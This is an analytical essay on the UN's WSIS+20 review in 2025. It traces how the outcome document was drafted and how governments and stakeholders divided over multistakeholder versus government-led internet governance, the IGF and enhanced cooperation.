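# The dispute between multistakeholder and multilateral governance in the WSIS+20 review

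## The two models of governance and the course of the 2025 review

On 17 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments had spent the second half of the year working on the text that closed the review, the General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), numbered 80/173. They argued in part about whether governments alone should make international policy for the internet or share that work with companies, engineers and civil society, a question the summit had left open.

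No state asked for a vote. The chair asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the draft, heard no objection and declared it adopted. At the UN this counts as consensus, which means only that nobody formally objected. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a transcript of the plenary, indicates how much disagreement remained. The United States dissociated itself from any language contrary to its positions and objected first to international organisations setting a standard that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet". Iraq spoke for the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, and said that joining the adoption did not necessarily mean satisfaction with every element. Russia said it was not bound by three paragraphs. Iran dissociated itself from the section on human rights. Israel, Argentina, Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria also entered reservations,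 mostly on other matters such as sanctions, occupied territories and gender. Such statements, known at the UN as explanations of position, put a state's reservations on the record without changing the adopted text.

### What the summit agreed and what it left open

The Geneva meeting of 2003 produced a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action, and the Tunis meeting of 2005 produced the Tunis Agenda. An adviser to the 2025 review describes the summit in *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a blog post for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network. By this account, the summit agreed on a vision (a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented Information Society"), a framework of "action lines" covering 18 policy areas, and a working method that included business, civil society and technical experts alongside governments. About 15 per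 cent of people used the internet at the time, compared with 74 per cent in 2025.

The Geneva summit did not settle who would pay to close the gap between connected and unconnected countries, or who would govern the internet. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, an account of the 2025 talks, traces both disputes. A task force on finance helped lead to a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund, which ended in 2009. A working group on internet governance proposed a discussion forum open to everyone, but could not agree on what role governments should play.

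The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. Anyone with a stake in the internet may take part, and the IGF has no power to make binding decisions. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have formed around it.

The Tunis Agenda offered "enhanced cooperation" to governments that wanted more than discussion. This process was meant to let governments carry out their roles in international public policy for the internet "on an equal footing", but the negotiators in Tunis never defined what it would consist of. In this passage, "equal footing" means equality among governments, while supporters of the IGF often use the phrase to mean equality between governments and everyone else.

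### Who speaks, who drafts, who decides

Multilateral governance is negotiation among states. Government delegations speak by right and others by invitation, diplomats draft the text, and states alone decide, by consensus or by vote. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments at each of these stages, including the decision. Participants usually seek broad agreement across the groups instead of voting.

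Real institutions do not always fit neatly into one of the two models. At the IGF, everyone can speak and an advisory group of mixed membership helps shape the programme, but the forum makes no decisions. The day-to-day running of the internet's core resources, such as domain names and addresses, is a harder case because non-governmental bodies do make decisions there. CircleID reports that Russia and some governments of the Global South are unhappy with this arrangement in particular.

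Who makes the decisions distinguishes the two models better than who is consulted, because hardly anyone now objects to consultation. A government can hear companies and campaigners, draft and decide only with other governments, and still call the process multistakeholder. According to CircleID, officials picture governance either as a hierarchy with governments at the top or as a network in which different groups hold different responsibilities, and people with either picture can endorse the same sentence.

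Under the Tunis Agenda's working definition, internet governance means that governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles", draw up and apply common principles, norms and rules, along with programmes and procedures for making decisions, and so shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. Supporters of the multistakeholder model point to the list of participants, since all three groups develop and apply the shared rules together, including the decision-making procedures.

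Supporters of a larger governmental role point to the phrase "in their respective roles". They argue that if roles differ, the role of deciding public policy belongs to the state. India took roughly this position at the adoption of the 2025 outcome document, supporting the multistakeholder approach of the IGF but also insisting on "the primary role of states" in global decision-making. The definition allows either reading, since it assigns no roles and gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them. Governments reaffirmed the definition in paragraph 88 of the outcome document without adding such a rule.

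### From the rules of the review to Rev.1

The review followed the multilateral model, in which governments negotiate, but other stakeholders were consulted. The General Assembly set the rules in resolution 79/277, adopted without a vote on 25 March 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Modalities for the overall review by the General Assembly*, 2025). Two ambassadors would act as co-facilitators and lead governments in negotiating an "intergovernmentally agreed outcome document" (CADE, *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on WSIS+20 review modalities*, 2025). Other stakeholders would give input in informal consultations, and some would speak at the closing meeting in December. The day after the resolution was adopted, a number of non-governmental groups asked for more, including livestreamed negotiations.

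The rules closely followed those of the ten-year review in 2015. The Group of 77 (2025) called them a "technical rollover" and said it looked forward to an outcome reached "through intergovernmental negotiations". The rules therefore established, before drafting began, that governments would decide on the text.

In April the President of the Assembly appointed Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya as co-facilitators. They consulted member states on 30 May and other stakeholders on 9 and 10 June, and then issued the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Review Elements Paper* (2025), which outlined topics and invited comments. Its passages on governance leaned towards the multilateral side. The co-facilitators credited multistakeholder cooperation with defining the WSIS process (paragraph 5), but they also repeated a formula from the summit's own documents, that internet governance "should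 be multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the full involvement of the other groups (paragraph 59). They called enhanced cooperation "critical" and promised to consider proposals for improving it. They did not yet take a position on the future of the IGF, whose mandate was up for renewal.

Discussion of the paper began within days, at the IGF's annual meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, and continued in consultations in July. Digital Watch found that participants in the July consultations broadly agreed on a permanent mandate for the IGF. They differed on enhanced cooperation, and some warned against reopening the issue.

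The co-facilitators published the zero draft, the first full text for negotiation, on 29 August. It proposed making the IGF permanent. CADE's *Zero Draft of WSIS+20 outcome document made available* (2025) notes that some provisions built on the text of the 2015 review and others repeated the Global Digital Compact, the UN's September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. More than a hundred written comments followed. In Global Partners Digital's *GDRC-WSIS Joint Submission to the WSIS Zero Draft* (2025), a coalition of 24 civil society organisations welcomed the draft as a significant step forward from the elements paper, partly because it now explicitly reaffirmed multistakeholder cooperation as a guiding principle. The Internet Society, a non-profit in the technical community, regretted that the draft set out no clear path to long-term funding for the IGF. The G77 and China were less satisfied,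 and in the Group of 77's *General comments by the delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (2025), delivered on 15 October, they asked for a more ambitious text and a better balance across its sections.

The first revision, Rev.1, came out on 7 November and drew another round of comments. The second, Rev.2, was the 3 December version of the United Nations' *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Its language on governance had changed considerably since June. In paragraph 89, the co-facilitators wrote that internet governance "must continue to be global and multistakeholder in nature", and they no longer described it as "multilateral". They kept enhanced cooperation in paragraph 92, as one of the Geneva and Tunis provisions that governance should continue to follow.

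### The December talks

Government delegations met at UN headquarters on 9 December to go through Rev.2 line by line, without non-state observers. According to CircleID, a majority seemed fairly satisfied with the text at the start. By Thursday 11 December, most of its 127 paragraphs were in brackets.

Negotiators put square brackets around wording that at least one delegation does not accept, and a text is ready for adoption once all the brackets are removed. A bracket may mark a dispute over a whole paragraph or a single adjective, so the number of brackets is a poor measure of how deep the disagreement went. It does indicate how much work remained in the five days before ministers arrived.

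That evening the co-facilitators issued Rev.3 and put it under a silence procedure. According to Afnic, the registry for France's .fr domain, this means the text has consensus if no member state objects within a set time. One objection is enough to "break silence" and reopen the talks. When delegations met again on the afternoon of Friday 12 December, a handful of governments had broken silence, challenging 55 paragraphs. (CircleID counts 55 out of 127, but the United Nations draft of 11 December ends at paragraph 126.) The United States said it could not support the document and indicated that it might call a vote. In CircleID's judgement, the whole review was close to collapse.

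The Assembly could have adopted the resolution by majority, but a vote would have ended a run of consensus texts on WSIS. Because the resolution is not binding, much of its value comes from consensus.

The co-facilitators spoke separately with the objecting governments and issued Rev.4 over the weekend. Several governments opposed that version too. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock of Germany, then took over and worked out a final compromise overnight. Delegations received it on the morning of Tuesday 16 December, as the closing meeting began.

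A comparison of the versions gives some idea of what the bargaining was about:

- **Governance and enhanced cooperation.** In Rev.3 the co-facilitators merged two separate paragraphs of Rev.2. The demand that governance remain multistakeholder and the reference to enhanced cooperation now stand side by side in paragraph 91, which went into the final text unchanged.
- **The IGF.** It was a "unique and global platform" in Rev.3. In Rev.4 it became "the primary multistakeholder platform" for discussing internet governance, a phrase from the Global Digital Compact. The wording on a dialogue among governments within the IGF changed in every version from Rev.3 on.
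- **Funding for the IGF.** Up to Rev.3 the Secretary-General was to propose a mix of core UN money and voluntary contributions. Rev.4 and the final text ask for a proposal and leave the sources of money open.
- **The Global Digital Compact.** Delegations "reaffirmed" it in the preamble of Rev.2. From Rev.3 on, the preamble does not name it and only welcomes the summit that adopted it.
- **The UN human rights office.** Rev.3 contained a request that the office help to carry out the action lines. Rev.4 merely recalls that it already does.

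Who asked for which change mostly has to be inferred. The United States opposed references to the Compact and Russia opposed a wider digital mandate for the human rights office, so the last two softenings were probably responses to their objections, though neither state was satisfied.

The final stage was hurried, and parties that agree on little else in this field (India, Iran, Israel, and the G77 and China) all complained at the adoption that it had lacked transparency.

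CircleID still counts the result as a gain for the multistakeholder side, citing how often the words "multistakeholder" and "stakeholders" appear. They occur 22 times in the 122 paragraphs of the Tunis Agenda, 19 times in the 71 paragraphs of the 2015 review, and 51 times in the 127 paragraphs of the 2025 review. The rate rose from about one mention in every five or six paragraphs in the Tunis Agenda to one in every two or three in 2025. This is weak evidence of a shift in power, because governments wrote the 2025 text under much the same rules as the 2015 text.

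The table gives the main demand of each actor, as far as the drafts, the comments on them and the closing statements reveal it.

| Actor | What it most wanted |
|---|---|
| United States | No endorsement of internet governance by international organisations |
| European Union | A multistakeholder internet, without an independent new institution for digital finance |
| G77 and China | Firm commitments on finance and a stronger dialogue among governments |
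| Russia | More say for governments over the internet's core resources |
| India | A primary role for states in global decisions, and heavier duties for richer countries |
| Iran | Enhanced cooperation put into practice, with the IGF as a complement to it |
| Technical community | A permanent IGF with secure funding |
| Civil society coalition | A text grounded in human rights law and multistakeholder cooperation |

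## The case for multistakeholder governance

Supporters of multistakeholder governance start from the fact that no government runs the internet. It consists of many thousands of separately owned networks, whose operators can exchange traffic because they follow the same technical standards and share one system of names and addresses. Engineers working through non-governmental bodies write most of those standards, and ICANN, a non-profit corporation, coordinates the names and addresses. ICANN (2025) summed up its message to the General Assembly in December 2025 as "The Internet works because collaboration works." At the same meeting, according to Digital Watch's transcript, the Internet Society praised governments for acknowledging the "physical reality" that networks have to interoperate to function.

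If the system depends on agreement among operators, a rule made without them may be unworkable or break something its drafters did not know about. The European Union's *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations* (2025), a written input of 25 July, argues that governments should not handle the key processes alone, because they often have little exposure to internet governance and lack a deep understanding of how the internet works. A speaker at the ten-year review, in the United Nations' *77th plenary meeting* (2015), said that intergovernmental institutions often cannot decide quickly enough to keep up with the internet.

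Non-technical knowledge is also relevant. In its *Statement to the UN General Assembly WSIS+20 High-Level Meeting* (2025), the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, objected to the figure that 74 per cent of people are online. The figure includes anyone who has used the internet even once in three months, so an African farmer who can afford a little data only now and then counts the same as a Wall Street professional who is always connected. People who work with such farmers are likely to notice this problem sooner than diplomats in New York.

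Officials' need for outside advice does not by itself justify sharing decisions with outsiders, since a ministry can hire engineers, hold hearings and then decide alone. Supporters answer that officials who only consult have little reason to act on what they hear. At a May 2025 session recorded in Digital Watch's *Workshop 11* (2025), Valeria Betancourt, an internet governance expert, wanted organisers to show participants how they had used each contribution. Jorge Cancio of the Swiss government warned that "weak processes lead to weak results, to weak ownership". Ownership seems the better argument for sharing decisions, because companies and network operators have to carry out much of what governments agree. It is more persuasive for decisions about running the network than for matters such as taxation or public spending, where governments can act without these groups.

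Estonia warned in the plenary debate that centralised or state-led control would endanger openness and risk fragmentation (United Nations, *General Assembly Speakers Push to Close Digital Divides*, 2025). If governments required networks within their borders to use different standards or naming systems, services built for one part of the internet might not work in another. The speaker in 2015 also feared that repressive governments would use greater control to promote censorship.

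The censorship argument is limited because governments already block websites and order shutdowns under their national powers, and no arrangement for managing names and addresses prevents this. The multistakeholder model can still keep them from gaining more control over the parts of the internet that everyone shares. Perhaps because of this limit, the European Union also asked for an explicit condemnation of shutdowns and a larger role for the UN human rights office. The EU does not oppose regulation as such, and in the plenary it promised to promote Europe's "digital sovereignty" alongside a free and global internet.

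Civil society groups put more weight on legitimacy. Global Partners Digital told the high-level meeting that consensus is not enough to make digital governance legitimate without sustained participation, human rights and accountability. These groups also want governments to be involved. The Association for Progressive Communications regretted that the call for governments to take part in the IGF seemed to apply only to developing countries. It wanted all governments to participate on an equal footing, alongside other stakeholders.

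### What supporters asked the drafters to change

In July, the EU objected mainly to the elements paper's wording that internet governance should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic". It asked the co-facilitators to replace this with paragraph 27 of the Global Digital Compact, under which governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It also opposed reopening the Tunis Agenda or negotiating a UN legal framework for internet governance. Its proposed reading of enhanced cooperation differed greatly from the Tunis Agenda's. Governments and everyone else would cooperate on an equal footing, with no connotation of "intergovernmental oversight".

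The United Nations' *Zero Draft* (2025) partly met the demands of those who support multistakeholder governance. Paragraph 104 now described the management of the internet as including "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder processes". The Internet Society welcomed the draft but called the commitment to multistakeholder governance "non-negotiable". The Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism (TCCM), whose members operate critical infrastructure and services, reviewed the draft paragraph by paragraph. The table compares its main requests on governance with the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Rev1* (2025).

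| Zero draft paragraph | TCCM's request | Result in Rev.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 103, definition of internet governance | Add that governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder" | Yes, in paragraph 87 |
| 104, rejection of "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures" | Keep it | No longer in the governance section |
| 106, qualities of the internet | Add "free", change "stable" to "reliable", and say that governance should be multistakeholder | None of these changes in paragraph 89 |
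| 108, enhanced cooperation | Add "among all stakeholders" | No change, in paragraph 90 |
| 109, past working group on enhanced cooperation | Only "recall" its work, without reviving it | Still "recall", in paragraph 91 |
| 110, coordination | Recognise the NETmundial+10 statement | A separate paragraph, 93, on the NETmundial+10 guidelines |

The EU and the technical community got the sentence they most wanted, nearly word for word from the Compact, but not their reading of enhanced cooperation. The rejection of state-controlled architectures, which closely followed the EU's July wording, appeared in only one draft of this section. It is unclear who had it removed, but its removal, while enhanced cooperation stayed in the text, suggests that negotiators found it easier to agree on the word "multistakeholder" than on any limit to what governments may do.

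### The United States: for the model, against a UN endorsement

The United States supports multistakeholder governance but does not want UN bodies to set the standard for it. On 9 April 2025, American officials addressed the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which reviews progress on WSIS. Their statement, *Review of the 20-year implementation of WSIS outcomes* (2025), called the multistakeholder model "the key ingredient in the success of WSIS" and asked the UN to extend the IGF's mandate. It also warned that "a regulatory approach centralized in the United Nations" would reduce national sovereignty and hinder innovation, and opposed tying WSIS to the Sustainable Development Goals, which the United States would no longer reaffirm as a matter of course. The same month, the United States voted against the commission's resolution on WSIS.

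The United States still took part in the negotiations. In October it sent line edits to the zero draft, beginning with a preamble that reaffirmed the WSIS vision of an inclusive information society (United States, 2025). In December it hinted that it might call for a vote, but did not. In its explanation of position, transcribed by Digital Watch, it objected to UN standard-setting and said that it "strongly supports a multi-stakeholder model of Internet governance". It also objected to the UN's plans for AI and to references to disinformation and hate speech, because it saw such references as a threat to free expression.

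The American position on the Global Digital Compact hardened during the year. In April the United States encouraged coherence between the Compact and WSIS, but in December it opposed any reference to the Compact.

The United States and the EU disagree about whether the UN should affirm the multistakeholder model. The EU holds that text every government has already accepted protects the model, because a government that wants to abandon it has to argue against its own earlier commitment. The United States objects that when the UN affirms how the internet should be governed, it also claims a say in the matter, which it could use differently later. This objection is coherent, but it is in tension with American support for the IGF, a UN forum whose mandate depends on the General Assembly. One way to reconcile the two positions is to accept the UN as a host for discussion but not as a source of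 norms.

American industry was less worried. On the day the resolution was adopted, CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, welcomed it for supporting core principles of internet governance (CCIA, 2025).

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, went further than the US government and argued in June 2025 for ending WSIS. A supporter of the multistakeholder model can easily reach this conclusion, because if non-state bodies already run the core of the internet, they do not need governments to confirm the arrangement every ten years, and each review gives governments a chance to change it.

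Most of the technical community preferred to keep the framework. TCCM considered the WSIS action lines broad and technology-neutral enough to remain suitable. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, a post on the Internet Society's blog, Rosas (2025) called the outcome "a significant victory", citing the permanent IGF and the reaffirmed definition of internet governance. A practical objection to ending WSIS is that governments that want more control might pursue it in bodies where non-state groups have less access. This seems to me the stronger argument, although it depends on where those governments would go next.

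### The São Paulo Guidelines

Since almost every government accepts the word "multistakeholder", much depends on the procedure behind it. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who moderated the session covered in Digital Watch's *Workshop 11*, recalled that people understood the term very differently, and that for some it was enough to "consult and then decide". The São Paulo Guidelines are an attempt to settle what a multistakeholder process involves.

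The guidelines come from NETmundial+10, a meeting in São Paulo in April 2024 that brought together governments, companies, civil society, academics and the technical community. They are meant to put into practice ten principles for internet governance processes that an earlier NETmundial meeting agreed on in 2014. According to the final report of NETmundial+10 (2024), an executive committee designed an online consultation, which ran from 1 to 15 April, and used the responses to prepare a draft. The process drew 154 written contributions, and more than 700 people took part in the two-day meeting in person or online, according to the statement of NETmundial+10 (2024). The guidelines are not binding, and two weeks was a short time for comments on a text intended for worldwide use.

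NETmundial's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* consist of 13 general guidelines and 12 steps. In shortened form, the steps for organisers are:

1. Define the issue, considering the views of everyone it affects.
2. Identify all relevant stakeholders, including affected individuals and communities.
3. Engage them throughout, for instance through consultations, surveys and workshops.
4. Publish clear information about the process, its aims and its results.
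5. Ensure equitable participation, including by marginalised groups.
6. Hold an open dialogue that encourages consensus.
7. Draft an outcome from the dialogue and consult the wider community on it.
8. Revise the draft, and report how the comments counted and why.
9. Reach the decision together with all relevant stakeholders.
10. Put the final outcome to the wider community, with a way for it to react if the outcome goes against its interests.
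11. Set up ways to carry out decisions and hold participants to their commitments.
12. Monitor the results and adapt the process.

A government could follow the first seven steps and still decide alone. Step 8 would require it to give reasons, and step 9 would require it to make the decision with others.

The guidelines address unequal power mainly by strengthening the weaker participants. Under them, organisers should be "mindful of power asymmetries" and provide the information, resources and skills that people need to take part effectively. Organisers should also respect linguistic diversity, offer training at every step and have a way to resolve conflicts. The 12 candidate guidelines offered for ranking in the April consultation included one on information, resources and skills, but the warning about power asymmetries and the requirement of "equal footing" were added later.

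This remedy does little to restrain powerful participants. The guidelines do not limit how many people a large company may send or how much it may spend on lobbying, and they do not specify who should fund weaker participants. Consensus can worsen the imbalance if a small group feels unable to object. In the May 2025 session, Bruna Santos, a member of the executive committee, called for a critical approach to consensus where power is unequal.

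Other speakers had practical doubts. Marília Maciel of Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, pointed out that the officials who write digital trade policy often know nothing about internet governance, let alone multistakeholder participation. Jacques Beglinger, a former secretary of the Swiss IGF, wanted to show that the method worked in internet governance before applying it to other fields. Switzerland had already begun using the guidelines to assess its national IGF.

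### From the guidelines to paragraph 94

The European Union brought the guidelines into the review in its *EU Statement* (2025) at the first preparatory meeting on 30 May. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, cited them as an authoritative reference in its comments on the elements paper, according to CADE's *GNI submits input to the WSIS+20 Elements Paper*. In July the EU asked for the guidelines' "practical implementation".

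The co-facilitators left the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines out of the zero draft's section on internet governance, and several organisations again asked for their inclusion. The Global Network Initiative wanted the text to cite them explicitly as a guiding document (CADE, *Global Network Initiative urges stronger human rights safeguards*). Global Partners Digital (2025) described adopting them as a practical way forward. The Association for Progressive Communications proposed naming them in paragraph 3, among the principles of the whole text, together with a call for meaningful engagement in both multilateral and multistakeholder processes.

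The co-facilitators chose weaker language for paragraph 93 of Rev.1, in which governments "take note of the NETmundial+10 guidelines" as a contribution to strengthening internet governance through "inclusive participation, balanced representation and openness". Much of this wording matches the EU's July input and probably came from it, but the request for practical implementation is missing. The guidelines' title covers "collaboration, consensus-building and decision-making", but Rev.1 leaves out decision-making. It also places the guidelines under internet governance, although they were intended for digital policy in general and as an inspiration for multilateral talks.

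Paragraph 95 of the United Nations' *WSIS+20 Rev2* (2025) kept the same wording. Paragraph 94 of the adopted outcome document still only "takes note" of the "NETmundial+10 guidelines" and does not name São Paulo.

The General Assembly explained in a 2001 decision that "takes note of" is a neutral term, expressing neither approval nor disapproval. Paragraph 94 therefore does not commit any state to follow the guidelines, pay for their use or report on them. It is useful because supporters can now cite a UN text adopted by consensus when they ask for better procedures elsewhere. The Association for Progressive Communications listed the reference among the parts of the outcome it valued, and still called the guidelines by their São Paulo name.

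### The review measured against the guidelines

For most of 2025, the review followed the first seven steps fairly closely. The co-facilitators published an outline before drafting, held open consultations and received more than a hundred written comments on the zero draft. They also set up an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, which the European Union had proposed in May to help them digest the many contributions. *EU non-papers on the 20-year review of the World Summit* presented the board as a complement to the guidelines. The board's members included Theresa Swinehart of ICANN and Jimson Olufuye of the Africa ICT Alliance, a private-sector association.

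The board gave non-state groups a regular way to communicate with the co-facilitators, but no part in the decision. Global Partners Digital says the board and other consultations made the exchange between the groups better informed. The organization also recommends more transparency, clearer selection criteria and stronger accountability if such boards are to have a lasting role.

Equitable participation was harder to achieve. In October, GDRC (2025), the coalition of civil society organisations that had commented jointly on the zero draft, warned that US restrictions on foreign visitors and pressure on non-profits made attending in person harder. Step 8 was only partly met, because outsiders can compare the drafts but mostly have to guess which comment led to which change.

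The review failed at step 9 of the guidelines because governments settled the text in December without non-state observers, the last part of it overnight. GDRC had asked to observe all the preparatory meetings and receive transcripts, but it had accepted that governments might hold the final stage in private. The closed talks were therefore compatible with at least this part of its request.

Step 10 was impossible because delegations had the final compromise for only a day before adopting it. Non-state groups spoke in the plenary before the adoption, for up to three minutes each, but the text was already final. Jordan Carter, a speaker at the May session on the guidelines, had warned that "three-minute interventions at a microphone are not the way to do it".

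It may be unfair to judge an intergovernmental review by rules for multistakeholder decisions. The NETmundial+10 statement sets a lower standard for multilateral processes, in which governments still make the decisions. Under that standard, other stakeholders should be able to contribute at every stage, including on draft resolutions, and organisers should document how they used the contributions and where participants disagreed. The consultations up to Rev.2 met much of this standard, but the December talks did not.

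CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* (2025) reports that the coalition still praised the co-facilitators' approach as inclusive and transparent. Several governments present in December complained that the approach was neither inclusive nor transparent.

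## The case for a larger role for governments

Governments that want more say over internet policy argue largely from a difference between the UN General Assembly and open forums. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size, while influence in an open forum depends on who can send people, prepare papers and come back the following year. In the WSIS+20 outcome document, the General Assembly reaffirmed "the sovereign equality of all States" (paragraph 4) and accepted that financial, technical and institutional constraints keep many developing countries from participating fully in digital governance (paragraph 5).

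According to paragraph 21, 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries. A country with few people online is likely to have few internet companies, network engineers or digital rights groups. In a forum open to all of these, a rich country may have several representatives, while a poor one may have only an overworked official, or nobody. Anriette Esterhuysen of the Association for Progressive Communications, who supports multistakeholder governance, accepted much of this at a July 2025 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Enhanced Cooperation in the Digital Age* (2025). She said that governments with fewer resources cannot be in many places at once, and that it was naive or Machiavellian to ignore such "power asymmetries".

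Another argument is that governments have authority over public policy and must answer for how they use it. Under paragraph 35(a) of the Tunis Agenda, policy authority for internet-related public policy issues is "the sovereign right of States". Russia listed this first among the achievements of WSIS in its answer to a questionnaire from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). A government that taxes a platform or fails to protect children online has to answer to its citizens and courts, whereas a company answers mainly to its shareholders and a campaign group to its members and funders. This argument is convincing for elected governments but much weaker for governments that their citizens cannot remove.

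In *The WSIS+20 Submission, G-77 & China Inputs* (28 July 2025), the G77 and China also complained that control of technologies, platforms and data governance was increasingly concentrated among large technology companies and developed countries. Their main example was sanctions. They counted 76 countries, with a third of the world's population, under what they call unilateral coercive measures. A company has to obey the state where it is based, so people elsewhere can lose a service because of a decision their own government had no part in.

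The objection to sanctions is probably the strongest part of the case, because open participation does not address it. A delegate from a sanctioned country can speak at the IGF, but this does not change what a company's home state requires of it. A multilateral forum might not help much either, since the United States defended sanctions as lawful and effective at the adoption and can refuse to give them up in any forum.

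Another difficulty is that equality among states protects governments from each other but does not protect people from their own government. Multilateral talks also need staff, and in October the G77 and China asked for flexible deadlines because their experts were busy with other UN negotiations and the COP30 climate conference. However, small delegations can negotiate as a bloc in these talks, as more than 130 countries did through Iraq.

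### Enhanced cooperation since Tunis

Enhanced cooperation was meant to give governments an equal say. In paragraph 68 of the Tunis Agenda, governments accepted that they should all have an equal role in international internet governance and should consult all stakeholders when making public policy. Paragraph 69 contains the call for enhanced cooperation, which excludes the daily technical running of the network except where this affects international public policy. Paragraph 70 adds the development of globally applicable principles for managing critical internet resources, such as the domain name system. Under paragraph 71, the UN Secretary-General was to start the process in early 2006 and involve all stakeholders in their respective roles.

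At the July panel, a Cuban participant who said he had been in the negotiating room described "enhanced cooperation" as a last-minute compromise. By his account, a group of countries coordinated by Brazil wanted a way to use the authority recognised in paragraph 35(a), but the negotiators could not agree on an institution. The British diplomat David Hendon then proposed enhanced cooperation. The negotiators recognised governments' right, agreed to the IGF, and left the mechanism for exercising the right for later.

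David Souter, a consultant on digital development, told the panel that the Secretary-General consulted internet organisations informally in 2006 and that the UN held an open consultation in 2010. He said participants disagreed about which issues enhanced cooperation covered and what form it should take. Some had in mind digital development in general, others mainly critical internet resources and the US government's relationship with ICANN.

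The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development then set up two working groups, both with non-governmental members. The first, in 2013–14, sorted international internet policy issues into seven clusters, including infrastructure, security and human rights. It reached consensus on some points but could not agree on a full set of recommendations, citing "the complexity and the political sensitivity of the topic". The second met from 2016 to 2018 and also ended without recommendations, because its members still disagreed about the objectives and scope of the process.

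Two participants drew different lessons. Peter Major, who chaired the first group, concluded that such a group should set out the competing options side by side instead of seeking consensus. Jimson Olufuye of the Africa ICT Alliance said that the second group had nearly succeeded, with almost everyone accepting the commission as the home of enhanced cooperation and a single country holding out for a new organisation. Even if he is right about the venue, the group's conclusion points to a wider disagreement. The Cuban participant objected that the commission's mandate covers only the follow-up and review of WSIS and would need to be broadened.

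The original grievance shrank in 2016, when the United States gave up its oversight of the internet's critical resources in the IANA transition. Some participants thought this settled the matter, but Major pointed out that others still wanted a place where governments could discuss issues such as cybersecurity and e-commerce on an equal footing. Esterhuysen named AI as a newer concern.

### What the G77 and China wanted to change

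The United Nations published the group's marked-up copy of the zero draft. Many of the edits restore language from Tunis, but several go further.

In paragraph 3, on the value of multistakeholder cooperation, the group wrote "multilateral and multi-stakeholder cooperation". It also had governments act "supported by" the private sector, civil society and others, whereas the adopted text lists governments alongside them. The zero draft already used "multilateral" to describe internet management in paragraph 104, so the group kept the word and added "inclusive" next to it.

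A new paragraph, 103bis, would have reaffirmed the right of states "to determine their national rules for Internet usage", in conformity with international law. The group also bracketed the sentence in paragraph 104 that rejected "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures". Elsewhere in the document it mostly used square brackets for words it wanted removed. Together these edits look like a defence of state control. The group may also have feared that other countries would call ordinary national regulation "state-controlled". It said in October that the internet must remain open, global and interoperable, but did not explain how this would fit with very different national rules.

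The group wrote that progress on enhanced cooperation had been "blocked" for twenty years. Its paragraph 109bis would let governments use the process to discuss and carry out their roles on "any issue related to digital world", which is far broader than the internet policy issues named in Tunis. Another addition would have had governments "take decisions" on digital cooperation within existing UN bodies, particularly the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. This addition is the document's clearest demand for multilateral decision-making, and it contrasts with the group's July submission, which said that enhanced cooperation required "structured multistakeholder collaboration".

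The group's position on the IGF also became more guarded. In July it had asked for a permanent forum. In the marked-up draft it entered a "reserve" on permanence, on the forum's reporting to other UN bodies and on strengthening its secretariat. A delegation enters a reserve when it has not yet accepted the wording but is not rejecting it. The group may have wanted something in return, such as progress on enhanced cooperation, or its members may have disagreed among themselves.

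### Differences among the governments

The group's members did not all want the same thing. Brazil, for example, strongly emphasised multistakeholder engagement in its own proposals, according to CADE's *Brazil’s proposals for the WSIS+20 Zero Draft emphasise equity, multistakeholder participation*.

India combined both views in its statement at the adoption, transcribed by Digital Watch. It welcomed the sentence that governance must remain global and multistakeholder, and said it expected a permanent IGF to make participation by developing countries more predictable. It also said that a better-organised process could have produced a clearer text on the primary role it claims for states. India therefore seems content with open discussion as long as governments keep the final say.

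Iran was more critical, complaining that the outcome document treats the IGF "as a substitute rather than a complement" to enhanced cooperation, which remains undefined and unimplemented. Iran accepted the multistakeholder approach as an important feature of WSIS, but said it must not undermine the central role of governments. It also wanted large technology companies to have clearly defined responsibilities towards users and national regulators.

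Saudi Arabia stressed national sovereignty and the right of states to regulate according to their own systems and cultures, and it supported the Tunis paragraphs on the responsibilities of governments. It entered a reservation on the term "community networks", partly because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, has not defined it. Community networks are usually small networks that local people build and run, so the objection concerns who may provide internet access as well as who makes policy.

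China's public language was surprisingly mild. A policy text in the state newspaper China Daily (2022) calls for "multilateral and multiparty participation" and respect for "cyber sovereignty", meaning a state's authority over the internet within its territory. In Zhang's report on the closing meeting, *China calls for inclusive digital future at UN information society review* (2025), ambassador Fu Cong spoke about 5G networks, submarine cables and fairer digital governance, but not about the role of governments. China could leave that argument to the G77, whose October statement reserved policy authority for states. China had also sent the ITU a paper in August, *Recommendations on ITU's continued advancement of the WSIS and SDG processes* (2025), which suggests that it wants an agency run by governments to keep a role.

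Russia, which is not a member of the G77, was much blunter. In its markup of the zero draft, published by UN DESA, it wrote that the multistakeholder model had "artificially reduced" the role of states and practically replaced their sovereign rights. It wanted to add an expression of regret that the second working group had failed, and a statement that enhanced cooperation needed further work. It left no comment on the paragraph making the IGF permanent. In a September 2025 paper for an ITU working group on internet policy, Russia also called for a system for managing critical infrastructure that is "immune to geopolitical challenges".

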